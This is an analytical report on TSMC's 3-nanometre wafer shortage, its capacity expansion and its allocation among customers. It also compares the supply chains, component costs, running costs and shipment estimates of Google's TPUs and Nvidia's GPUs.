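Chiam and colleagues forecast in March 2026 that AI will account for 86 percent of N3 output in 2027. That would reduce the share left for phones, PCs and other products from just over 40 percent to 14 percent in a year. The shortage explains only part of that fall, because phone designers had already planned to move some products to the newer 2-nanometre process, N2.

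### How many N3 wafers TSMC makes

TSMC does not disclose how many N3 wafers it makes, but its reported revenue allows a rough check on TechNode's estimate of 160,000 to 175,000 a month for the second quarter of 2026.

| Quarter | TSMC revenue | N3 share of wafer revenue | Estimated N3 revenue | Wafers a month at $20,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $33.7bn | 28% | $8.0bn | 134,000 |
| Q2 2026 | $40.2bn | 30% | $10.2bn | 171,000 |
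| Q3 2026 | $46.7bn | 33% | $13.1bn | 218,000 |

The figures for late 2025 come from TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in January. Those for the third quarter of 2026 come from 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of the October call. TSMC also earns money from packaging and other services, so the calculation counts 85 percent of total revenue as wafer revenue. Epoch AI's figure for N3 revenue in late 2025 implies the same ratio.

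The second-quarter result falls within TechNode's range. The third-quarter result is probably too high, because prices reportedly rose by up to 15 percent. At $23,000 a wafer, the estimate drops to about 190,000 wafers a month. Even so, output seems to have risen by roughly 40 percent in three quarters, before any of the new N3 fabs opened.

TSMC got the extra wafers from its existing plants by converting 5-nanometre tools to N3 work, raising productivity and having its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines support one another. Chiam and colleagues say it also moved some process steps to other fabs, and they expected N3 lines to run above 100 percent of their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. This account is consistent with the fall in the 5-nanometre family's share of wafer revenue, from 35 percent in late 2025 to 28 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

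### What limits expansion

TSMC's tightest physical limit is space in clean rooms, the dust-free halls it has to build before it can install chipmaking machines. Wei said in January that a new fab takes two to three years to build, so TSMC's 2026 spending would add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027. He hoped the gap between supply and demand would narrow in 2028 or 2029.

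An old TSMC planning rule made the N3 shortage worse. Wei explained in October that the company normally stopped adding capacity to a node once it had reached its target. The rule suited a market in which phone makers moved to the next node every few years. Sunny Lin, an analyst at UBS, pointed out in January that a node's revenue used to peak in its second or third year of mass production but now peaks in the fourth or fifth. Most accelerators reached N3 when, under the old pattern, demand for it would have been falling.

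It is less clear whether a shortage of chipmaking tools limits TSMC's capacity. In July, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said the company foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans because it worked with suppliers well in advance, but by October he described equipment supply as tight. Testing can also delay production. Wei said in July that some products needed more testing and that testers were in short supply. He has also worried that Taiwan may not have enough electricity for TSMC to expand.

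Forecasting demand may matter as much as building factories. TSMC needs five to seven years to develop a new process, build capacity for it and bring it to high volume, so it has to commit money long before it knows how many chips customers will buy. It asks its customers, mostly chip designers, for their plans, then checks with the cloud companies that buy the designers' chips. Wei told analysts in July that "all the truth together is not a truth," meaning that forecasts can be honest individually but wrong in total. One likely reason is double counting. If Nvidia, AMD and Google each expect to supply the same data centre, all three will include it in their forecasts and the total will be too high.

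TSMC therefore checks independently on the progress of data centres, including their buildings and server racks, so that its chips do not end up in storage. In October, it reported sending its own team to inspect construction and power supply in the United States. By January, cloud companies had told Wei that the supply of TSMC's chips, rather than electricity, was limiting them.

The checks have not revealed spare supply so far. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026) reports that on the October call, TSMC said it expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. The company also said that its total capacity had historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year. According to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026), Wei could not say whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC was building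 capacity.

### Capital spending and the new N3 fabs

TSMC's capital spending has roughly doubled in two years:

| Year | Capital spending | Revenue | Spending as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $29.8bn | about $90bn | 33% |
| 2025 | $40.9bn | $122bn | 34% |
| 2026 (plan) | $60–64bn | about $176bn | 34–36% |

The 2024 revenue figure is calculated from TSMC's reported growth of 35.9 percent in 2025. The 2026 figure uses the 44 percent growth forecast reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

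In January 2026, TSMC expected to spend $52–56 billion that year. By April, it expected to spend near the high end of that range, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. It raised the budget to $60–64 billion in July and left it unchanged in October. About 70 to 80 percent of the budget goes to advanced processes. Another 10 to 20 percent covers packaging, testing, mask making and other items. TSMC moves money between packaging and wafer production as bottlenecks appear.

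Some of this money pays for new N3 capacity at four sites:

| N3 fab | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| New fab in Tainan, Taiwan | first half of 2027 |
| Second fab in Arizona | third quarter of 2027 |
| Additional fab in Tainan | first half of 2028 |
| Second fab in Japan | 2028 |

TrendForce reported that TSMC's plan in April included only one new fab in Tainan and gave the Arizona date as the second half of 2027. In October, TSMC announced another Tainan fab, citing strong customer demand. The Arizona and Japanese fabs are also being built because governments want production outside Taiwan.

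Chips from much of the new N3 capacity will not reach data centres until 2028 or later, because a fab's output rises gradually after it opens and a wafer can take up to six months to become finished chips. N2 may ease the shortage sooner. TSMC expects to more than double its annual N2 capacity in 2027, and each phone chip that moves to N2 frees N3 capacity for other chips.

TSMC had nearly 20 fabs under construction in October. It was also discussing using capacity at Terafab, a chip factory project started by Tesla and SpaceX, although Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any shared plant.

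### Does TSMC build too little?

The technology analyst Ben Thompson blames the shortage on TSMC's caution. In *TSMC Risk*, published in Stratechery in January 2026, he argues that TSMC is rationally protecting itself against idle fabs, which leaves the cloud companies with the risk of a shortage. Nearly all of a foundry's costs come from building and equipping its fabs. If demand disappoints, TSMC still has to bear those costs, and the spare capacity can hold down its prices for years. If TSMC builds too little, it loses some extra profit, but the cloud companies lose the revenue they could have earned with more chips.

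The newsvendor model, a standard tool in operations research, shows how this can happen. A company has to choose its capacity before it knows demand. On average, it earns most by building until

P(demand ≤ capacity) = u / (u + o)

Here u is the loss on each unit of unmet demand, and o is the loss on each unit of idle capacity. Suppose, for illustration, that TSMC loses $10,000 on every missing wafer and $10,000 on every idle one. It should then build enough capacity to meet all demand with a probability of 10,000 ÷ 20,000, or 50 percent, and accept a shortage half the time. Now suppose that customers lose another $40,000 on every missing wafer. The best capacity for TSMC and its customers together would meet all demand with a probability of 50,000 ÷ 60,000, or 83 percent, leaving a shortage a sixth of the time.

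As historical evidence, Thompson cites TSMC's spending after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which fell in both 2023 and 2024 even though cloud companies were increasing their investment sharply. TSMC's own totals support him. It spent $167 billion from 2021 to 2025, including $101 billion in the last three years, so it averaged $33 billion a year in 2021 and 2022. It then spent about $30 billion in both 2023 and 2024. Since a fab takes two to three years to build, spending in those years helped determine how many wafers TSMC could make in 2026.

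TSMC's management has described the incentive in similar terms. In January, Huang said the company would keep planning with discipline so that its fabs stayed well used through good and bad years. He named high utilization, the result of strong demand and disciplined planning, as a major reason for TSMC's profitability. Wei said he was "very nervous" about spending more than $50 billion in a year and that a careless investment would be a disaster.

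TSMC's actions in 2026 fit Thompson's account less neatly, because a company determined to keep its customers short would be unlikely to expand this much. When he wrote, the midpoint of TSMC's planned capital spending for 2026 was $54 billion, 32 percent more than in 2025. TSMC later raised the midpoint to $62 billion, 52 percent more than in 2025. It also broke its own rule against building new fabs for a node that has reached its target, and it promised to invest another $100 billion in Arizona.

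But TSMC's revenue has risen almost as fast as its spending. It invested about a third of its revenue in each year from 2024 to 2026, so it has not taken on much more risk relative to its size. The extra money also buys less capacity than the totals suggest. Wei attributed the July increase to demand and higher tool prices, and TSMC pays substantially more for each unit of N2 capacity than it did for N3.

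TSMC's low spending in 2023 and 2024 could have been a forecasting mistake rather than deliberate caution. Epoch AI estimated that the four largest US accelerator designers used only about 10 percent of the world's leading-edge wafers even in 2025. A planner who believed in AI might still have underestimated how many N3 wafers AI chips would need a year later. TSMC works with customers at least two to three years before production, so it had better information than outsiders. It probably knew about the designs but expected them to sell in smaller numbers.

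Spending figures alone cannot show whether TSMC forecast too little demand or chose to build less than its forecast required. Thompson's argument is most convincing as an explanation of why TSMC tends to err by building too little capacity. He expects the problem to last until Samsung or Intel becomes a serious alternative, because TSMC would then risk losing customers as well as extra sales. Wei said in July that TSMC always considers competition when it plans, and in October that it had no intention of leaving business to others. Neither remark shows that competition caused the spending increases.

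TSMC's budget for 2027 will be a better test. The company has not published it yet, but in October the average forecast in a Bloomberg survey was $75 billion. Goldman Sachs expected $85 billion and UBS $90 billion. These forecasts are 21 to 45 percent above the middle of the 2026 range. If TSMC's revenue grows more slowly than that, it will be taking more of the risk itself.

### How TSMC divides its capacity

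TSMC could in theory end the shortage by raising prices until enough customers stopped buying, but it has chosen not to. Wei told analysts in July that customers could not survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold increase, and Huang calls the company's pricing "strategic, not opportunistic." Prices have still risen. Brett Simpson of Arete Research estimated in January that the average wafer price had increased by around 20 percent in each of the previous two years, partly because customers were buying more advanced wafers. Tom's Hardware also reported a 20 percent increase for CoWoS packaging.

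Demand still exceeds supply despite these price increases. Robert Sanders, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, said in July that he and his colleagues on the call assumed demand for 3-nanometre and newer wafers was 30 to 50 percent above what TSMC could make. Wei would not give a number but called the gap very big. Customers willing to pay TSMC's prices are therefore not guaranteed wafers.

Chip designers have to request capacity early. TSMC said in January that it works with customers at least two to three years ahead, and that cloud companies were contacting it directly to request capacity for their suppliers. The checks on data centres probably affect allocation as well as construction. A designer whose buyers have buildings and power ready can make a stronger case than one whose chips might sit in a warehouse, although TSMC has not said that it ranks customers this way.

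**Prepayments and purchase commitments.** A customer that prepays gives the foundry money before it receives the wafers. A customer that makes a purchase commitment must buy an agreed quantity or pay compensation, even if its own sales disappoint. Either arrangement would move some of the risk in Thompson's argument back to the customer, giving TSMC more reason to build. TSMC's management did not mention either as a condition for getting capacity on the January and July calls, so the role of these arrangements in the N3 shortage is unconfirmed. Wei said in July that some of TSMC's customers finance the companies that buy their chips, but that TSMC had not done the same.

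**Order size and value.** Chiam and colleagues report that AI customers had clear priority over consumer electronics in 2026. They give several reasons. Accelerators bring TSMC more revenue per chip because they have large dies and complex packaging, and AI has driven most of the company's growth. The big AI developers have also committed to buying computing power for years ahead, while phone and PC sales have little room to grow.

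TSMC has not confirmed such a ranking. When asked in July about the outlook for different AI chips, Wei said TSMC was working with customers to balance the supply of wafers for CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators. In January, he had stressed that TSMC also had to supply many wafers to phone makers.

TSMC's revenue has shifted towards AI, but this does not prove that the company supplied phone makers with fewer wafers. High-performance computing, the category that includes accelerators and CPUs, rose from 58 percent of revenue in 2025 to 68 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while phones fell from 29 to 21 percent. Phone chips still brought in about $9.8 billion that quarter, compared with an average of $8.8 billion a quarter in 2025. Higher prices and seasonal demand for new phones may explain the increase.

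There is little evidence that TSMC rewards customers for loyalty. Wei often names customer trust as one of TSMC's three foundations, along with technology and manufacturing, but he means that customers trust TSMC. When an analyst asked in July whether the company depended too much on a few large buyers, he replied that there were many new players in AI. Long-standing customers have a practical advantage because they already know TSMC's processes and have designs ready to manufacture. Wei estimates that a designer needs about five years to learn a new foundry's technology, prepare capacity and reach high volume.

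### What a cut in phone orders could free

Because TSMC cannot quickly make many more N3 wafers, one designer can gain a large number only if another gives them up. Chiam and colleagues thought phone makers were the most likely source. Phone makers had planned for slight growth in 2026, but expensive memory was raising phone prices, and there were signs sales would fall by more than 10 percent.

Chiam and colleagues start from 437,000 N3 wafers for phone chips in 2026, a little over a fifth of TSMC's N3 capacity at TechNode's estimate. Besides the case in which a quarter of these wafers go to AI designers, they consider one in which only 5 percent do:

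| Share of phone wafers moved | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Rubins per wafer | Extra TPU v7s | TPUs per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21,850 | about 0.1 million | 4.6 | about 0.3 million | 13.7 |
| 25% | 109,250 | about 0.7 million | 6.4 | about 1.5 million | 13.7 |

The chips-per-wafer figures come from dividing the number of chips by the number of wafers. The two Rubin figures differ because Chiam and colleagues round to the nearest 100,000 GPUs. At 6.4 per wafer, moving 5 percent of the wafers would produce 140,000 Rubins, which also rounds to 100,000. The larger scenario therefore gives the better estimate of Rubins per wafer. A wafer yields about twice as many TPU v7s as Rubins, but the two chips differ in performance, so these counts alone can't establish which use would produce more computing power.

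Even the larger transfer would not end the shortage. It would add about 9 percent to the roughly 1.2 million N3 wafers that AI designers were already expected to use in 2026. The chips made from those wafers would also need packaging and memory. A Rubin carries 288 gigabytes of memory, 50 percent more than a Blackwell, so 700,000 of them would need an amount equal to about 5 percent of the HBM demand that Chiam and colleagues estimate for 2026. Memory makers would have to supply this when memory was already short.

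Moving a quarter of the wafers is an extreme case. If phone makers gave up 10 percent, to match a 10 percent fall in sales, TSMC could make roughly 280,000 more Rubins or 600,000 more TPU v7s. The number could be smaller still, because N3 goes mainly into expensive phones. Wei said in January that buyers of these phones were less sensitive to memory prices, and that phone customers had not changed their behaviour. By July he was more cautious about consumer products, but TSMC's phone revenue rose by 10 percent in the third quarter.

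### Reported changes in allocation

The most specific recent reports come from the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, which relies largely on unnamed people in the supply chain. In September 2026, Chen reported that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced wafer and packaging capacity. Amazon's chip subsidiary, Annapurna, had gained more N3 capacity after sending TSMC more finished AI chip designs for manufacture. TSMC had also adjusted its allocation in response to changes in other large orders and in how customers arranged wafer production and packaging. MediaTek and Google's TPU were among those affected.

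Packaging shares may change again in 2027. Morgan Stanley expects AMD to use more CoWoS as AI agents increase demand for processors, and expects Nvidia's share to fall, according to *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026). Nvidia could still get more packages with a smaller share. For example, if total capacity grew by 50 percent while Nvidia's share fell from 60 to 50 percent, it would get 25 percent more.

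Google reportedly cut its 2026 TPU production target from 4 million to 3 million because it could not get enough CoWoS packaging, but this claim deserves less confidence. It has no confirmed original source, and TSMC's management gave no TPU figures on its January or July call. The explanation is plausible, since Wei said in July that tight packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth, but his statement doesn't confirm that Google cut its target.

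Either target would have been ambitious, given Epoch AI's estimate of 441,000 TPUs for the first quarter of 2026. Google would have needed an average of about 850,000 in each remaining quarter to reach 3 million for the year, and nearly 1.2 million to reach 4 million. Google has some room to work around a CoWoS shortage. Chiam and colleagues report that the TPU and Trainium programmes were both adopting EMIB, Intel's rival packaging technology, to different degrees.

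*TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reported that by October, people in the supply chain thought TSMC was using its position more openly. They thought that in that month's earnings call, the company was increasingly explicit about the bargaining power its technology and scale give it.

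## How the supply chains of Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs differ

Google designs its TPUs but relies on partners, mainly Broadcom and increasingly MediaTek, to prepare the designs for manufacture and arrange production. Nvidia does this work itself. Google's chain therefore includes an extra company that has to earn a profit, yet a TPU can still cost less to run than a comparable GPU. Both chains depend on TSMC and the same three makers of HBM.

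### How a TPU works

Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers. A GPU does this with many small matrix units, while a TPU has a few very large ones. According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, each TPU unit is a grid of 128 by 128 multiplying cells in older models and 256 by 256 in newer ones.

Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, describe how the grid works:

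1. The chip loads the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) into the cells and leaves them there.
2. The input data flows in from one edge.
3. Each cell multiplies the data by its weight, adds the result to a running total and passes the total to the next cell.
4. The finished results come out at the far side.

The grid doesn't write running totals back to memory between steps, which saves time. A 256 by 256 grid does 65,536 multiplications per clock cycle.

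Large models need thousands of chips that exchange data constantly. Every training TPU since the fourth generation connects directly to six neighbours in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around. In slides for a talk, Google's Norman Jouppi describes these links as 50 times faster and 10 times cheaper than Ethernet, the standard way to connect computers. Many are short copper cables or tracks on a circuit board.

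A rack of TPUs holds 64 chips in a 4 by 4 by 4 cube, and optical fibres link the cubes through switches with tiny moving mirrors. If a rack fails, Google can turn the mirrors to connect another one.

Programmers usually write TPU software in JAX, a Google framework. The XLA compiler translates the code into instructions for the chip and schedules the movement of data. Most AI software for Nvidia's GPUs relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

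### From the first TPU to the eighth generation

Google announced the first TPU in May 2016. It could only run trained models, a task known as inference, but *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that it delivered 30 times the performance per watt of contemporary GPUs. Its ordinary memory was too slow, so Google switched to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the second generation, the first designed for training.

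| TPU | Year | Peak speed (16-bit, trillion operations a second) | HBM per chip | Chips in the largest system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 2017 | 46 | 16 GB | 256 |
| v3 | 2018 | 123 | 32 GB | 1,024 |
| v4 | 2021 | 275 | 32 GB | 4,096 |
| v5p | 2023 | 459 | 96 GB | 8,960 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | 2025 | 2,307 | 192 GB | 9,216 |
| 8t | 2026 | – | 216 GB | 9,600 |
| 8i | 2026 | – | 288 GB | 1,152 |

The eighth-generation figures come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), which gives peak speeds only for 4-bit numbers. The table includes the 8i but leaves out other TPUs intended mainly for inference, such as v6 (Trillium).

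The eighth TPU generation is the first with separate designs for training (8t) and inference (8i). In a wrap-around grid of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, data may need 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops to reach the farthest chip. The 8i uses a different network that cuts this to seven, which helps when a model has to send each piece of text to specialised parts spread over many chips. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists two more versions, the 8tx and the 8i Max.

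Google publishes little about the process nodes its TPUs use. Jouppi and colleagues say the training TPUs started at 16 nanometres. Chiam and colleagues say Ironwood and the eighth generation both use TSMC's N3 family, whereas heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reported that TSMC was "apparently" using 2-nanometre technology for the eighth generation. N3 is probably correct, because that claim comes from a detailed model of which customers use TSMC's N3 wafers.

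*Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI* (Peddie, 2026) reported in September that Google had gone from one new TPU every two years to two in one year. *Google outlines AI compute expansion, speeds TPU cycle to 6 months* (Lin, 2026) put the new cycle at six months. Jouppi and colleagues say that an accelerator takes two to three years to design, make and deploy, so at a six-month pace Google would have four to six TPUs in progress at once.

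A faster cycle lets Google adapt its chips to new kinds of models sooner, but it makes manufacturing harder to plan. Each design needs its own masks and tests, and TSMC wants to discuss orders two to three years ahead. Google would also have to spread each design's development cost over fewer chips if total output stayed the same. This probably helps explain why Google is adding design partners.

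### The two chains side by side

| Step | Google's TPUs | Nvidia's GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Chip architecture | Google | Nvidia |
| Design for manufacture | Broadcom, MediaTek | Nvidia |
| Wafer and packaging orders | mainly the design partners | Nvidia |
| Processor wafers | TSMC | TSMC |
| Packaging | mainly TSMC | mainly TSMC |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Stock of unsold chips | the partners | Nvidia |
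| System design | Google | Nvidia and server makers |
| Route to the user | Google's own use, cloud rental, direct sale | sale to cloud companies, server makers and AI developers |

**Design partners.** Google decides what the chip should do and how it is organised. Broadcom provides design services and packaging, and hands the manufacturing to TSMC, according to 龙玥's *博通大跌之际，这家投行放出“大卫星”* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* names Broadcom as the design partner for Ironwood and the 8t, under an agreement that runs to 2031, and MediaTek as the partner for the 8i and some cheaper versions. It also reports that Google was discussing another inference TPU and a memory processing chip with Marvell, a US chip designer.

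Reports disagree about the 8i. Heise online also names MediaTek as the lead partner, but Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities, attributes the 8i series to Broadcom, according to Sina's *郭明錤：谷歌预计将调整TPU 8t与8i系列2027年出货比重* (2026). Kuo was writing mainly about the 8i Max, so the versions may have different partners. For the tenth generation, Google is adding partners and giving MediaTek a larger role, according to *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role* (Liu, 2026).

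Nvidia negotiates directly with TSMC for its wafers and packaging. For TPUs, Google depends largely on the capacity its partners can get, although cloud companies also lobby TSMC on their suppliers' behalf. One partner, Broadcom, also needs the same kinds of capacity for other customers, including Meta and OpenAI. Having a second partner gives Google some protection if Broadcom runs short, and more leverage in negotiating Broadcom's fees.

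Epoch AI divides Nvidia's $21.4 billion of inventory into $8.8 billion of finished goods, $8.8 billion of unfinished goods and $3.8 billion of raw materials. It assumes that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made up about half of the raw materials for GPUs. Buying memory early helps Nvidia in a shortage, but Nvidia also bears the loss if it can't sell the chips. It wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 GPUs in 2025 after the United States restricted their export to China.

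Google's partners hold the unfinished TPUs, but it is less clear who buys the memory for them and how far in advance. The partners' risk is probably lower than Nvidia's, because Google can use the chips itself if outside demand weakens.

**Systems.** Google designs its own boards, racks, networks and cooling. With TPU v3, it could not use a system until all 1,024 chips and their cables had arrived and passed testing. Since v4, the optical switches have let it use each rack of 64 chips as soon as that rack is ready, so an uneven supply of parts causes less delay.

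Nvidia's NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs through separate switch chips, the newest of which use scarce N3 wafers. Training TPUs do not need such switch chips because each TPU contains its own router. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google now uses its own Axion processors as hosts in TPU systems, instead of buying host processors from another designer.

For years, outside customers could only rent TPUs through Google's cloud. Ironwood is the first generation that Google also sells outright, and Anthropic has agreed to take more than a million TPUs, some bought and some rented. Google now competes directly with Nvidia for some customers but still buys Nvidia's GPUs for its cloud.

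### What goes into the price

Google's Ironwood TPU and Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU, are a good pair to compare because each has two processor dies and 192 gigabytes of HBM. Their components seem to cost about the same.

| Estimated cost per chip | Ironwood | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor silicon | $1,460 | $860 |
| HBM | $2,940 | $2,940 |
| Packaging | $910 | $1,280 |
| Other parts | $600 | $600 |
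| Total | about $5,900 | about $5,700 |

These are rough estimates:

- The silicon cost for Ironwood assumes 13.7 chips from a $20,000 N3 wafer, the rate implied by Chiam and colleagues' figures. For the B200, it assumes 20.4 from a $17,500 wafer, with the yield of the invented accelerator in the earlier worked example.
- Memory costs $15 per gigabyte, and 2 percent of packages fail.
- A packaging wafer holds 13.5 packages of either chip. It costs $12,000 for the CoWoS-S used in TPUs and $17,000 for the CoWoS-L used in Blackwell.
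- The $600 for other parts is an assumption within Epoch AI's range of $250 to $800 for different accelerators.

The next layer is the seller's margin. If a company keeps a share m of the price after paying its production costs, then

price = cost / (1 − m)

Epoch AI estimates $5.46 billion of Broadcom revenue and 441,000 TPUs for early 2026, or about $12,400 per TPU. If Ironwood sold at this average and Broadcom paid for all $5,900 of its components, Broadcom's gross margin would be about 52 percent. The average includes cheaper v6e chips, so Ironwood probably costs Google more than $12,400. The volume estimate also depends on Epoch AI's assumptions about prices, so the average isn't independent evidence of what Broadcom charges.

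Nvidia's margin on a B200 is not public. With $5,700 of components, a B200 would sell for $19,000 at an assumed margin of 70 percent and $28,500 at 80 percent. In either case, margins would account for almost all of the price difference between the two chips.

Users care more about how much a chip produces for its cost. Ibarra and colleagues tested how cheaply each chip could run Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters. They counted both input and output tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Their hourly costs are estimates of the total cost of ownership. They publish only Google's, $1.03, but the others can be calculated from the ratios they report.

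| | Ironwood, Google's own use | Ironwood, outside buyer | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per chip-hour | $1.03 | $1.21 | $1.73 | $2.26 |
| Tokens per second per chip, heavy load | 9,364 | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Cost per million tokens, heavy load | 3.1¢ | 3.6¢ | 5.4¢ | 7.0¢ |
| Cost per million tokens, faster service | 15.4¢ | 18.1¢ | 22.2¢ | 27.6¢ |

For example, an Ironwood under heavy load handles 9,364 tokens a second, or about 33.7 million an hour. At $1.21 an hour, a million tokens cost 3.6 cents. Each user gets about 20 tokens a second under this load, and the chip can serve fewer people at once in the faster service, where each user gets 100.

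An outside buyer of Ironwood pays 33 percent less per token than an owner of B200s under heavy load, and about 19 percent less for the faster service. These figures exclude the cloud company's profit, which a customer who rents either chip also has to cover.

The comparison favours Ironwood in some respects. All the chips used 8-bit numbers, but Nvidia's GPUs can also use 4-bit numbers, which are faster but reduce quality somewhat. Ironwood doesn't support 4-bit numbers natively, and Nvidia leads when its GPUs use them. Nvidia's larger GB300 racks also gave about 30 percent more performance per dollar at moderate response times when they ran the two stages of inference (reading a prompt and writing the answer) on separate groups of chips. Outside users could not yet do this well on TPUs.

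Ironwood also took longer to begin answering under heavy load, averaging 5.4 seconds compared with 3.8 for the B200 and 2.4 for the B300. The comparison covered a single model, on which Google's engineers had worked closely with outside software teams.

Google's own account of its returns is consistent with this, though it lacks detail. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said AI servers earned back their cost in less than two years, and those with Google's own chips in half that time (Liu, 2026, *Google TPU pays back investment in 1 year*). Servers with TPUs could pay back faster because they cost less, or because Google uses them for more profitable work.

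### How many TPUs and GPUs there are

Neither company publishes its volumes, and forecasts for TPUs differ by millions.

| Year | TPUs | Nvidia data-centre GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.4 million (Mizuho) | at least 5 million (calculated below) |
| 2026 | 4.3 million (Mizuho) | 8.2 million (Fubon) |
| 2027 | 8.8 million (forecaster unnamed) to 10.7 million (Mizuho) | – |
| 2028 | 12–15 million (Fubon) to 35 million (Mizuho) | 12.4 million (Fubon) |

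Mizuho is a Japanese bank and Fubon is a Taiwanese financial group. The 8.8 million figure comes from *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027* (Duprey, 2026). The Next Web attributes almost the same numbers as Mizuho's to Google, but 龙玥 traces them to Mizuho's interviews with people in the supply chain, so they are probably not Google's own projections.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025. At 13.5 packages per wafer, these would make about 5 million GPUs. The real number should be higher, because Nvidia's older GPUs have smaller packages and more of them fit on a wafer.

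Mizuho's figure of 4.3 million TPUs for 2026 looks too high. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, an Epoch AI analysis, puts Broadcom's third-quarter shipments at roughly 800,000 TPUs, about 65 percent more than in the second quarter. That implies about 485,000 in the second quarter. With Epoch AI's figure of 441,000 for the first, the nine-month total is about 1.7 million. Google would need 2.6 million more in the fourth quarter to reach Mizuho's figure, over three times as many as Broadcom supplied in the third. MediaTek's chips would count towards this, but they are unlikely to fill a gap that large so soon.

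Shipments depend on customers' capacity to install chips as well as on chip supply. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in September that the company could ship "significantly more" but wondered whether customers could install the chips in time (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). Tan also said the forecast could rise if Broadcom secured more supply.

The reported plan for up to 15 million TPUs comes from a Fubon research note, not from Google. TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026), filed under rumours, gives the figure as 12 to 15 million ninth-generation TPUs by 2028, each with four processor dies. It compares this figure with Nvidia's annual shipments, but "by 2028" could mean a total over more than one year.

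If the four dies were the same size as Ironwood's and had the same yield, each wafer would provide enough for about 6.9 of these TPUs. Google would then need roughly 1.7 to 2.2 million wafers, about as many as TSMC's whole N3 family could produce in 2026. If each TPU had 288 gigabytes of HBM, as the 8i does, the memory would cost $52–65 billion at $15 per gigabyte, compared with $35 billion for the entire HBM market in 2025. TSMC and the memory makers are expanding, so 12 million TPUs may be possible, but Google would have to get a much larger share of both wafers and memory than it has now.

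Mizuho's figure of 35 million is much harder to believe. Counterpoint Research expects all the big cloud companies together to receive about 15 million custom accelerators in 2028. Wolfe Research put Google's TPUs at about 7 million, and 龙玥 reports that Mizuho's own earlier model gave a similar figure for custom chips.

Even near-term orders can change considerably. In November 2026, Kuo reported that Google had cut its 2027 orders for the 8i series by about a million, or 20 percent, which implies that it had originally ordered around 5 million. Google was changing its mix of 8t and 8i chips, so its total TPU output may fall by less.

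### Why unit counts mislead

A small inference TPU and a large training GPU each count as one chip, so chip counts can be a poor measure of computing power. In You's figures for Broadcom, shipments rose by 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, but the computing power they provided doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s. The average TPU went from the equivalent of about 2.1 H100s to 2.5 because newer chips made up more of the total.

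The same problem affects comparisons between Google and Nvidia. Mizuho's figure of 2.4 million TPUs for 2025 and Epoch AI's estimate of 81,000 CoWoS wafers imply about 30 TPUs per wafer, over twice the 13.5 assumed for Ironwood and the B200. This is plausible because many of that year's TPUs were small. Trillium, for example, had about 32 gigabytes of memory, a sixth of the B200's. Google made up to half as many accelerators as Nvidia in 2025, but used about a fifth as many packaging wafers and an eighth as much HBM by value.

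Peak speed is a better measure than unit counts, but only if the number format is the same. Google advertises nearly three times as much computing power for a full 8t system as for an Ironwood one, but it is comparing 121 exaflops (billion billion operations a second) in 4-bit numbers with 42.5 in 8-bit numbers. Gupta and Mugazambi say the 4-bit format doubles the speed of the 8t's matrix units. At 8 bits, a full 8t system would therefore reach about 60 exaflops, roughly 1.4 times as much as Ironwood.

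The most useful measure of a chip for a particular user is how much work it does on that user's own models at the required speed. Supply is better measured in wafers, packages and gigabytes of memory.

### The cost of moving software

A developer short of GPUs can't simply run the same programs on TPUs. Most AI developers write in PyTorch, a framework that works best on Nvidia hardware. Google's earlier method translated PyTorch models into JAX, but the extra layers caused problems. Its replacement, TorchTPU, lets PyTorch use a TPU as an ordinary device. It was still in private testing in early September 2026, with an open release planned for October.

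Even with TorchTPU, someone has to tune the program for the chip. A TPU's large grid wastes capacity when a model's matrices are too small to fill it. The attention layers of Llama 3 8B, for example, have a dimension of 128, while Ironwood's grid is 256 cells wide. The compiler fills the rest with zeros, so those layers can use at most 50 percent of the grid. A dimension of 64 lowers the limit to 25 percent. GPUs work in smaller pieces and lose little speed on such models.

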